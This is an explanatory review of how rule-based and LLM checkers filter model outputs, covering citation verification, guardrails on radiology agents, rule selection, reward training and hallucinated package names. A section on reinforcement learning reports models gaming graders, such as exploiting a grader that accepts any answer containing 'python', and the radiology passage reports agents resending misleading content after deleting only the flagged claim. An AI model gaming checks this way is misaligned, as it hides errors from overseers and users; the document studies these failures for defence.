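The system can instead have the model review the answers that the rules reject, and withhold an answer only if the model also rejects it. The combined rates are then c₁ × c₂ and f₁ × f₂, so both fall. TinyV and general-verifier, the small models that rechecked rejected mathematics answers, were used this way.

The third arrangement needs rules that can return "undecided". The rules decide the cases they can, and the model judges the rest. The combined catch rate is the share of wrong answers that the rules reject, plus the share they leave undecided multiplied by the model's catch rate. The combined false rejection rate is calculated the same way from right answers.

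The next table applies this arithmetic to the measured rates of bibtex-updater and Sonnet working from memory. The published results imply that bibtex-updater left undecided about 17 percent of false entries and 10 percent of valid ones.

| Arrangement (calculated) | Catch rate | False rejection rate | Entries the model reads at 2% false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 82.0% | 5.1% | None |
| Model alone | 91.6% | 16.1% | All |
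| Both must pass, rules first | 98.5% | 20.4% | 93% |
| Rules first, model on undecided entries | 97.9% | 6.6% | 10% |
| Model reviews the rules' rejections | 75.1% | 0.8% | 7% |

Requiring answers to pass both the rules and the model works best when a wrong answer does great harm and a person can recover right answers that were rejected. Having the model review the rules' rejections works better when errors are rare or losing a right answer is a serious problem. Sending the model only the entries the rules can't decide gives most of the gain in catch rate, with a small rise in false rejections and few model calls.

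These calculations assume that the two checkers err independently, which is unlikely. For example, an obscure paper may be both missing from the databases and unknown to the model. If the same answers tend to fail both checkers, requiring answers to pass both will catch fewer errors and reject fewer right answers than the table shows, while having the model review rejections will do more of both. The undecided entries may also be harder than average for the model.

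A firm could also give the model the rules' findings and let it decide. Kim and colleagues tried this with GPT-5.1, which then caught 84.3 percent of false entries and rejected 14.4 percent of valid ones. This was much better than GPT-5.1 alone, but bibtex-updater alone had a far lower false rejection rate and almost the same catch rate. The model often overruled correct findings. For entries with swapped authors, the rules caught 98.5 percent, GPT-5.1 alone caught 44.8 percent, and GPT-5.1 with the rules' findings caught only 47.8 percent.

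Letting the model decide worked better on 341 citations that ChatGPT had written for literature reviews, about half of them false. GPT-5.1, with optional access to bibtex-updater, caught 97.5 percent of the false citations and rejected 4.5 percent of the valid ones, excluding 22 citations it left undecided. The rules alone caught 92.9 percent of the false citations and rejected 7.6 percent of the valid ones. The valid citations were all to journal articles listed in the databases, so the model seldom had to interpret a partial match.

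### What the model added to the rules

The third arrangement had the best result in the first table. Bibtex-updater judged the entries first, then Sonnet received only the unresolved ones and could make up to five lookups for each. The system rejected any entry that Sonnet couldn't resolve either. The arrangement caught 99.0 percent of false entries and rejected 3.7 percent of valid ones.

Judging by the counts, the model seems to have contributed very little to this. The first stage rejected 384 entries, cleared 498 and passed 237 to Sonnet. Sonnet rejected 151, cleared 2 and left 84 unresolved, and the system then rejected those 84. Rejecting all 237 without using a model would have changed the outcome for only two entries. It would still have caught about 99 percent of false entries and rejected about 4 percent of valid ones.

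When GPT-5.1 replaced Sonnet, it cleared 11 of the 237. The published rates imply that at least 10 of those 11 were false, so the model made the result worse in that version.

The model also can't have caused the fall in false rejections from 5.1 to 3.7 percent, because it never received the entries that the rules had rejected. The first stage rejected 384 entries outright and cleared 498, while bibtex-updater on its own rejected 523 and cleared 442. If bibtex-updater on its own also rejected every entry it left undecided, it would catch 98.7 percent of false entries but reject 14.0 percent of valid ones.

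The model helped considerably with biomedical citations. The tool's rules require full author names, a single publication year and exact journal names, and biomedical records often don't fit. When Kim and colleagues tested 152 valid and 300 false biomedical entries, the rules left 71 percent of the valid ones undecided.

| What happens to undecided biomedical entries | Catch rate | False rejection rate |
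|---|---|---|
| Pass them all | 77.7% | 11.2% |
| Reject them all (calculated) | Not reported | About 82% |
| Let Sonnet 4.6 judge them | 97.5% | 18.9% |

Sonnet cleared about 96 of the 108 valid entries that the rules had left unresolved. In the main test, a model could have cleared few valid entries, because at least 216 of the 237 unresolved entries were false.

### A tool built alongside its test

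Kim and colleagues developed bibtex-updater alongside the benchmark, whose error categories partly match the tool's steps, which gives the tool an advantage. They therefore leave it out of their ranking and treat its results, including those of the combined systems, as an upper bound.

Some evidence suggests that bibtex-updater does more than reproduce the benchmark's labels. An audit found 52 real papers that the researchers had wrongly labelled as false, and the tool had accepted 40 of them. It also did well on the ChatGPT citations, which other researchers had collected and checked by hand. But 12 of those citations gave a real paper the wrong authors, and the tool caught only 3 of them. In the main test, it caught 98.5 percent of swapped authors. The sample of 12 is small, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the main test's artificial errors were easier to catch.

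The ranking also depends on what counts as a false citation. About a quarter of the false entries in the benchmark describe a real paper inaccurately, for example by naming the wrong conference. ICML's 2026 instructions don't count a wrong conference name as a hallucinated citation. On the second set of entries, the system with Sonnet rejected 99.3 percent of these inaccurate entries and bibtex-updater alone rejected 59.7 percent. If such entries counted as valid, the false rejection rate would be about 35 percent for the combined system and 24 percent for the rules alone. The rules alone would then rank first on an overall measure that uses all four cells of the two-by-two table.

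The true share of false citations is probably far lower than the 2 percent that Kim and colleagues use as a realistic figure. The company GPTZero found false citations in 53 (1.1 percent) of the 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference. If each of those 53 papers had two false citations among 50 references, about 0.04 percent of all citations would be false. When Kim and colleagues checked real submissions themselves, the share was indistinguishable from zero.

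Suppose a conference receives 10,000 papers with 50 references each, and 200 of the 500,000 references (0.04 percent) are false. At the measured rates, bibtex-updater would catch 164 of them and flag about 25,500 valid ones. Adding Sonnet to check unresolved entries would catch 198 and flag about 18,500 valid ones. If Sonnet instead reviewed the entries bibtex-updater rejected, the two would catch about 150 and flag about 4,100 valid ones, assuming their errors are independent. When false references are this rare, a second check on rejected entries saves far more work than one on unresolved entries.

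Even then, more than 95 percent of the flags would be wrong. Kim and colleagues point out that a flag is an accusation against a named author, and recommend that it lead only to human review.

### Checking an agent before it acts

An agent can revise a rejected action, so a false rejection may only delay it. *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) tested a system of this kind with made-up patients. Six agents summarised findings, prepared drafts for meetings about cancer patients, and updated the status of follow-up examinations. Of the 48 scenarios, 43 also had a second version with a plausible but misleading statement, such as a letter that named the wrong side of the body.

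Each agent worked through all 91 versions under three levels of protection, for a total of 1,638 episodes. The first level had only basic permissions and input checks. The second added 11 rules. For example, a cited document must belong to the right patient and examination, and an event must have a record before the agent can claim it happened. At the third level, an LLM checker also reviewed every action that passed the rules. The checker was Gemma-4-31B, which is small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers.

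When a rule blocked an action, the agent received the reason and could revise the action up to twice. In one episode, a scan had revealed an unexpected blood clot in the lungs, and nobody had told the referring doctor. The agent tried to save a summary that also included a finding from the previous day's X-ray and marked that finding as already communicated. A rule blocked this because the cited report belonged to a different examination. The agent removed the statement, asked for someone to report the clot, and finished correctly. Without the rules, the same agent had left out that request, and Eminovic and colleagues counted the omission as a serious error.

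They defined a serious error as one that could immediately affect a patient's care. Separate code compared the agents' entries with a reference that three radiologists had agreed on.

| | Permissions only | Rules added | Rules and LLM checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes with a serious error | 19.4% | 16.7% | 13.2% |
| Tasks completed correctly | 60.1% | 63.4% | 64.9% |
| Blocked actions | 0 | 196 | 595 |
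| Block precision | – | 36% | 32% |

The rules lowered the rate of serious errors by 2.8 percentage points, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of 6.1 points to a rise of 0.5, so the true effect could be zero. Adding the checker lowered the rate by a further 3.5 points (95 percent interval 0.7 to 6.3). Together they lowered it by 6.2 points (3.0 to 9.5). These figures combine the six agents, which was not part of the original analysis plan. No single agent's results were precise enough to show an effect.

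### Most blocks were unnecessary

Rules alone blocked 196 actions, of which 71 would have caused a violation and 125 were harmless. One rule produced 63 of the 125 false rejections. It rejected any status claim that had no check written for it, mostly statements that a task was complete. The other ten rules had a block precision of at most about 53 percent.

Block precision also varied between agents. It was 11 percent for Claude Sonnet 5.5, which made the fewest serious errors, and 73 percent for Gemma-4-31B. This fits the earlier finding that the same rules reject more right answers for each wrong one as the model improves. GPT-6.1-Sol is an exception. It also made fewer errors than average, but 8 of its 13 blocked actions were harmful. With so few blocks per agent, chance could explain much of the variation.

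Adding the checker tripled the number of blocks and left block precision almost unchanged, so it stopped more harmful actions and many more harmless ones. Eminovic and colleagues don't report how many harmless actions passed, so the false rejection rate is unknown. On earlier development tasks, the checker stopped 3 or 4 of 20 correct action sequences. Two other models the researchers considered as checkers stopped 8 and 12 of 20, though with earlier versions of the prompt.

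Despite these false rejections, the agents completed slightly more tasks correctly with each layer, although both increases could be due to chance. The blocks probably did so little damage because the agents could revise after each one. If the system had ended the task at the first blocked action, hundreds of harmless actions would have counted as failures.

Revision still takes time. With both layers, MiniMax M3 made 12.2 tool calls per episode instead of 9.0, and its working time rose from 120 to 171 seconds, excluding the checker's time. Some tasks also went unfinished. In one episode, the system blocked four harmless versions of MiniMax M3's summary. The agent then asked for clarification and never saved the summary. Although the episode contained no serious error, someone would still have had to write the summary.

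Of the 170 episodes with at least one justified block, 41 still ended with a serious error. In some of these, the agent removed only the claim that had triggered the rule and sent the misleading content again.

### What both layers missed

Misleading documents caused many of the remaining errors. With both layers in place, 17.4 percent of episodes with a misleading statement ended in a serious error, compared with 8.3 percent of those without one. The agents had usually read the misleading document, and 58 percent of the erroneous statements cited it as their source. A rule can confirm that a cited letter exists and concerns the right patient, but it can't detect that the letter names the wrong side of the body.

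An LLM checker could in principle detect that the letter contradicts the hospital's own report, but a more capable checker didn't help. Eminovic and colleagues repeated the test for two agents with Claude Sonnet 5.5 in place of Gemma. Sonnet blocked 135 actions, compared with 240 for Gemma, and its block precision was 28 percent, compared with 32. The rate of serious errors was 2.1 points higher with Sonnet, but the confidence interval ran from 4.3 points lower to 8.4 points higher. The researchers suggest that the remaining errors appeared well supported to both checkers.

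### Giving a checker only a veto

Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, studied a related failure, in which models that judge whether evidence supports a claim choose a side when the evidence conflicts. The models could answer that the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, conflicts or is insufficient. One claim was that face masks cause a lack of oxygen. According to the evidence, they don't in healthy people, but it included a caution about long use by people with lung disease. A panel of three models answered "refutes" with an average confidence of 96 percent, although the correct label was "conflicting". The panel chose a side on 28 of 150 claims with conflicting evidence.

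Xu then added a validator in which Claude Haiku 4.5 divided each claim into parts and labelled the evidence for each part, and fixed code turned those labels into a decision. When the validator replaced the panel, accuracy on claims with one-sided evidence fell from 78 to 39 percent.

Xu also tried using the validator only as a veto. If it found mixed evidence for any part of a claim, the code changed "supports" or "refutes" to "conflicting". A poor checker does less harm as a veto than as the main judge because it can't switch an answer between "supports" and "refutes", but it can still withdraw right answers. With the veto alone, a larger share of the remaining "supports" and "refutes" answers were wrong than when the system withheld answers with low confidence. Adding the veto to the confidence threshold gave a modest improvement over the threshold alone, but the interval included zero,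 so these results don't show that the veto worked.

A more specific question may work better. Xu asked four models, in a new request, whether the evidence had two sides. Only two of the models met the conditions set in advance for a valid test. If answers were rejected whenever these two models reported a conflict, the filter would catch about two thirds of the cases where they had wrongly chosen a side, and would wrongly reject fewer than 12 percent of the cases where they had chosen correctly. These rates apply only to this one kind of error.

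## How should a set of rules be chosen and kept working?

A developer should choose rules as a set, test them on answers already known to be right or wrong, and measure them again whenever the data or the model changes. Language models can write candidate rules, but some of these rules reject every answer.

### Choosing a set

Shankar, Li and colleagues (2024), in *SPADE*, described the first systematic method. It starts from the changes developers make to their prompts, because these often record what went wrong. Suppose a developer asks a model to write notes recommending films to users. The first notes are too long, so the developer adds a limit of 100 words. Later, the developer adds an instruction not to mention a user's race. Each addition suggests a check. SPADE turns them into a filter in three steps:

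1. GPT-4 reads each change to the prompt, lists the properties a good output should have, and writes Python functions to test for them.
2. The developer labels a few dozen outputs as good or bad, and the program runs every candidate check on them.
3. A solver chooses the smallest set of checks that catches enough of the bad outputs without rejecting too many good ones.

The last step is an integer program, a type of optimisation problem in which each check is either in the set (1) or out of it (0). The solver minimises the number of checks, subject to two limits on the set as a whole:

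catch rate ≥ α and false rejection rate ≤ τ

Shankar and colleagues call the catch rate "coverage" and the false rejection rate the "false failure rate". They set α to 60 percent and τ to 25 percent. Some of the functions ask a language model a question, such as whether a reply is concise, so the chosen sets include both post-condition checks and LLM checkers.

The limits have to apply to the whole set because false rejections add up. One pipeline for suggesting outfits had 106 candidate checks. When tested alone, 67 of them each stayed within the 25 percent limit, but together those 67 rejected 88 percent of the good outputs.

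Choosing the smallest set can remove useful checks when there are few labelled outputs. For example, if none of those outputs is too long, a length check catches nothing and the solver drops it. A second version of SPADE is therefore designed to keep every check that could catch something the others would miss. It uses GPT-4 to identify which checks make others unnecessary, and 82 percent of the overlaps GPT-4 identified were real.

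The table combines the results for nine pipelines, which had 416 candidate checks in total. The rates are averages over the pipelines.

| Method | Checks chosen | Catch rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every check that meets the limit alone | 235 | 99.7% | 31.6% |
| Smallest set | 18 | 75.1% | 12.2% |
| Keep checks for unseen failures too | 168 | 92.7% | 10.3% |

Shankar and colleagues report that the last method chose 14 percent fewer checks than the first and reduced false failures by 21 percent, but both figures are percentage points. The average share of candidate checks chosen fell from 56 to 42 percent, and the false failure rate fell from 31.6 to 10.3 percent, a reduction of two thirds.

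The rates would probably be worse on new outputs, because the researchers used the same outputs to choose the checks and to score them. The samples were also small, with 19 to 60 good outputs per pipeline. By the rule of three, a set of checks that rejects none of 60 good outputs could still have a false rejection rate of 5 percent.

A limit of 25 percent is also far too high for an accurate model. Almost half of the labelled outputs in these pipelines were bad, whereas a model that is right 98 percent of the time gives only 20 wrong answers per 1,000. A filter at that limit would catch at most those 20 and reject 245 right answers. If losing a right answer is as bad as releasing a wrong one, the firm should set τ no higher than about 2 percent.

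Some of the same researchers later studied how to propose better candidates. *PROMPTEVALS* (Vir, Shankar and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,087 prompts that developers had shared publicly, with 12,623 criteria for checking the outputs. Two small models trained on this collection scored 20.93 percent higher than GPT-4o at proposing criteria. The score measures how closely a model's proposals match a reference list. GPT-4o also wrote the reference lists, with extra steps to add missing criteria and remove poor ones, and the small models were trained on lists made in the same way. Vir and colleagues did not run the resulting checks on any outputs, so they report no catch rate or false rejection rate.

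### Can a model write the rules?

An early study found that models could write useful rules, but that the rules less likely to reject right outputs also caught fewer errors. *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* (Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2023) tested postconditions that GPT-4 wrote for the 164 programming problems in HumanEval. Of the conditions meant to cover the whole task, 63 percent accepted every right output in the tests, and these caught 85 percent of faulty programs on average. Of the simple conditions meant to cover one aspect of the task, 77 percent accepted every right output, but these caught only 52 percent of faulty programs.

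How many faulty programs a condition caught depended heavily on what it tested. Conditions that tested the type of the result, such as whether it was a whole number, caught 27 percent of faulty programs, while those that required the result to equal a calculated value caught 89 percent. The models' postconditions also caught 64 bugs in a collection of past bugs from real Java projects.

A model can also make a condition too strong or too weak. *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* gives the example of a function that returns the largest number in a list. If the condition also requires the result to be non-negative, it rejects −2, the right answer for the list −5, −2, −10. This is the same mistake as the firm's rule against negative totals. If the condition only requires the result to be at least as large as every number in the list, it accepts 20 for the list 5, 2, 10, although 20 isn't in the list.

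The researchers asked 24 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, to write full post-conditions for 40 tasks. All 24 failed on one particular task, which asked for the string with the longest run of a repeated letter. The conditions that Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.0 wrote for it also counted repeated digits. Some faulty conditions were hard to detect. Of Claude 3.7's conditions that passed the hand-written tests, 9.6 percent failed when the researchers added automatically generated tests.

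Newer models still write rules that reject too many right answers. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 19 models write a program for each of 222 agent tasks, such as handling a customer's order or fixing a software bug, to judge whether a solution was right. They then ran the programs on 4,993 solutions that the models had not seen. Depending on the model, the programs caught 79 to 96 percent of wrong solutions but accepted only 21 to 70 percent of right ones. GPT-6 Astra did best overall, with programs that caught 94.6 percent of wrong solutions and accepted 67.4 percent of right ones.

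Yin and colleagues looked more closely at GPT-6 Astra under four combinations of software and reasoning effort. In each, between 68 and 75 of the 222 programs rejected every solution, right or wrong, and these programs caused 93.3 to 95.5 percent of all false rejections. If the tasks had similar numbers of right solutions, the remaining programs rejected only about 2 to 4 percent of the right solutions they checked. A program that rejects everything also catches every wrong solution, so the programs that did this inflated the average catch rate.

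Many of the faulty programs enforced a requirement that the task didn't contain. In one banking task, the program's list of allowed tools left out a permitted one that only looked up past disputes, so the program rejected all nine right solutions. In a shopping task, the program identified office items by keywords that didn't include headphones, so it counted two items instead of three and again rejected all nine right solutions.

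The models had tested their programs, but the tests did not expose these faults. Yin and colleagues examined 16 faulty programs in detail. For eight of them, the model had tried only solutions that happened to meet the unnecessary requirement. For the other eight, the model never got its program to accept a solution but submitted the program anyway.

### Testing on known right answers

Testing a rule on one known right answer is enough to catch a rule that rejects everything. Testing on a few more catches most of the other bad rules, as it did with DeCon's model-written postconditions. But a few examples can't show that a rule rarely rejects right answers. The table gives the chance that a rule accepts every right answer in a test, assuming it is equally likely to reject each one, independently of the others.

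| False rejection rate | 3 right answers | 10 right answers | 50 right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 80% | 0.8% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 20% | 51% | 11% | Under 0.1% |
| 2% | 94% | 82% | 36% |

The test answers also need to differ from one another. Yin and colleagues suggest varying a solution in a way the task allows, such as using a different permitted tool, and checking that it still passes. They did not test how much this helps, but it would have revealed the missing lookup tool in the banking task.

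The firm also needs to test its rules on known wrong answers, preferably real mistakes by its own model, because a rule that accepts everything would pass a test that used only right answers.

Glock, Wöß and colleagues (2026), in *Data Quality Rule Generation with LLMs*, combine both kinds of test. Their system writes rules for customer records and similar data, which people and other programs produce, but a firm could use the same steps for a model's answers. A language model receives a faulty record, such as an Austrian address with the postal code "A-1220" where the code should be four digits, and proposes rules that would catch the fault. Ordinary code then narrows down the proposals:

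1. It discards rules that don't run.
2. It discards rules that miss the original fault or flag a correct value in the same record.
3. It measures how well each rule finds other errors of the same type. A rule against postal codes beginning with "A-", for example, misses "A6020".
4. It considers only rules that flag no correct records in a set of test data, and repeatedly adds the one that finds the most remaining errors.

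In tests on five datasets, the models proposed 193 to 27,745 rules at a time, and the final sets contained 2 to 136. On four datasets, these sets found at least half of the faulty records with no false alarms. Glock and colleagues appear to have used the same test data to choose and score the final rules, so the results may be somewhat worse on new data.

Allowing a few false alarms sometimes helped find many more faulty records. On tax records, accepting six false alarms raised the share of faulty records found from about 30 to 99.6 percent. On flight records, relaxing the limit found only 9 percent more of the faulty records and caused far more false alarms. The firm therefore has to try several limits on its own data.

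### How rules stop working

A rule can get worse without any change to its code. A new supplier may print dates differently, or a new or updated model may write totals in words.

Lists go out of date as well. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, studied how often models recommend software packages that don't exist. A package is ready-made code that programmers download from a public registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. Earlier versions of the study used lists of package names from 2025. When Churilov looked up 2,464 supposedly invented names in the live registries, 161 belonged to packages that had existed when the models suggested them, so a filter using the old lists would have rejected real packages.

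Glock and colleagues propose adding rules whenever an error gets through. This helps with new kinds of error, but if the firm only ever adds rules, the filter will reject more and more right answers. A missed error may cause a failed delivery, which somebody notices, but a false rejection may look like a correct one. The firm should therefore also record which rule rejected each answer, have a clerk label some of the rejections, and remove or repair rules with low block precision.

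The share of answers rejected is an easy warning sign, because the firm can track it without labelling anything. In the firm's original trial, the filter rejected 5.8 percent of answers. If a new invoice format raised the false rejection rate from 2 to 10 percent, the share rejected would jump to 13 percent. But a steady share doesn't prove that nothing has changed:

| | Original trial | Later |
|---|---|---|
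| Answers the model gets right | 90% | 90% |
| Catch rate | 40% | 22% |
| False rejection rate | 2% | 4% |
| Answers rejected | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| Block precision | 69% | 38% |

The firm therefore needs to label new samples of both released and rejected answers from time to time, and after any change of model or prompt. It should also keep its old labelled answers and run the rules on them after every change to the code. This would show whether an edit had broken a rule, but not whether the invoices had changed.

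Each time it measures the rates, the firm should also recalculate the balance of gain and loss, because the model may have improved.

### Training a model to pass the check

Developers also use automatic checks to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The model may then learn to give wrong answers that score well. If the firm trained a model using only the rule that totals must not be negative, the model could get a perfect score by answering 0 for every invoice.

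Gupta and Joshi conclude from their review of 58 studies that the type of error a check makes matters more than how often it occurs. Random errors, which don't depend on anything in the answer, mostly slow learning. In a simplified theory they cite, the speed of learning is proportional to the catch rate minus the false rejection rate, c − f. If the two are equal, the model learns nothing, and if f is larger, training makes the model worse. A filter likewise raises precision only if c is larger than f.

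Wrong acceptances that the model can learn to trigger are much more harmful. They can stop progress or destroy a model's accuracy, sometimes even when they are rare at first. In one experiment, researchers made a grader accept any answer containing the word "python". The trained model got 0.6 percent of answers right, compared with 85.6 percent when the grader was without this fault. Models also learn to avoid false rejections. When a grader rejected right answers in English, the model learned to answer in Chinese.

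Most of the evidence comes from mathematical tasks and a single family of models, Qwen, which 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used. Random errors can reduce final accuracy when training time is limited. Most of the graders had a reference answer or a set of tests to compare with, so a post-condition check probably gives a model more ways to pass with a wrong answer.

Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring a check's errors on the model's own answers at both the start and the end of training, and comparing its scores with those from a more trustworthy source. A firm that trains on its rules should keep some labelled answers out of training. The catch rate it measured before training no longer applies afterwards, because the model has learned which answers pass. Choosing between prompts by how many answers pass can cause a milder form of the same problem, since it may favour a prompt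 that produces wrong answers the rules can't detect.

### When an attacker makes a wrong answer pass

Invented package names are also a security risk. If a model recommends a package that doesn't exist, an attacker can register that name and publish harmful code under it. A programmer who follows the model's advice then installs the attacker's code. A rule that rejects names missing from the registry won't catch an invented name once an attacker has registered it.

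Churilov tested five models released between October 2025 and March 2026 on almost 200,000 programming requests. Between 3.6 and 5.0 percent of the packages the models mentioned did not exist. All five models invented the same 104 names, so an attacker who registered one of them could reach users of several companies' models.

Attackers don't seem to register many of the package names that models invent. Within about six months, somebody had registered 25 of the 2,282 names. At least one of the new packages contained malware, and Churilov did not inspect the contents of most of the others. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

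A lookup six months later would still have rejected 98.9 percent of the invented names. But this catch rate is misleading because it weights every error equally. Trying to install a package that doesn't exist usually just produces an error message. Only the 1.1 percent of names that pass the lookup could lead someone to install an attacker's code.

The lookup also rejects some correct programs. Python programmers install the image-processing package OpenCV as "opencv-python" but import it as "cv2", so a search for a package called "cv2" can fail. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, fixed this with a table of 24 such pairs. Their checker consults the table only when the registry doesn't contain the name, so if an attacker registers "cv2", it examines the attacker's package instead of assuming the name means OpenCV.

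For package names that do exist, Raj and Sahu added a classifier, a small statistical model that flags suspicious packages. The most important features were the package's number of maintainers and whether it linked to a page on GitHub, a site where developers share code. A hand-written rule using two features worked as well as the classifier. In their tests, the system flagged 179 package names. About half existed on PyPI, so a lookup alone would have passed those names.

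Not all of those packages were harmful. The name "pil" accounted for 36 of the 90 flags on existing packages, and "PIL" is the correct way to refer to the image package Pillow in code, so many of these flags may have been false rejections. An attacker could also add a GitHub link or extra maintainers to make a package look genuine. A firm could instead allow only packages it has already approved. An attacker couldn't get past that rule by registering an invented name, but the rule would also reject every useful package the firm hadn't yet reviewed.
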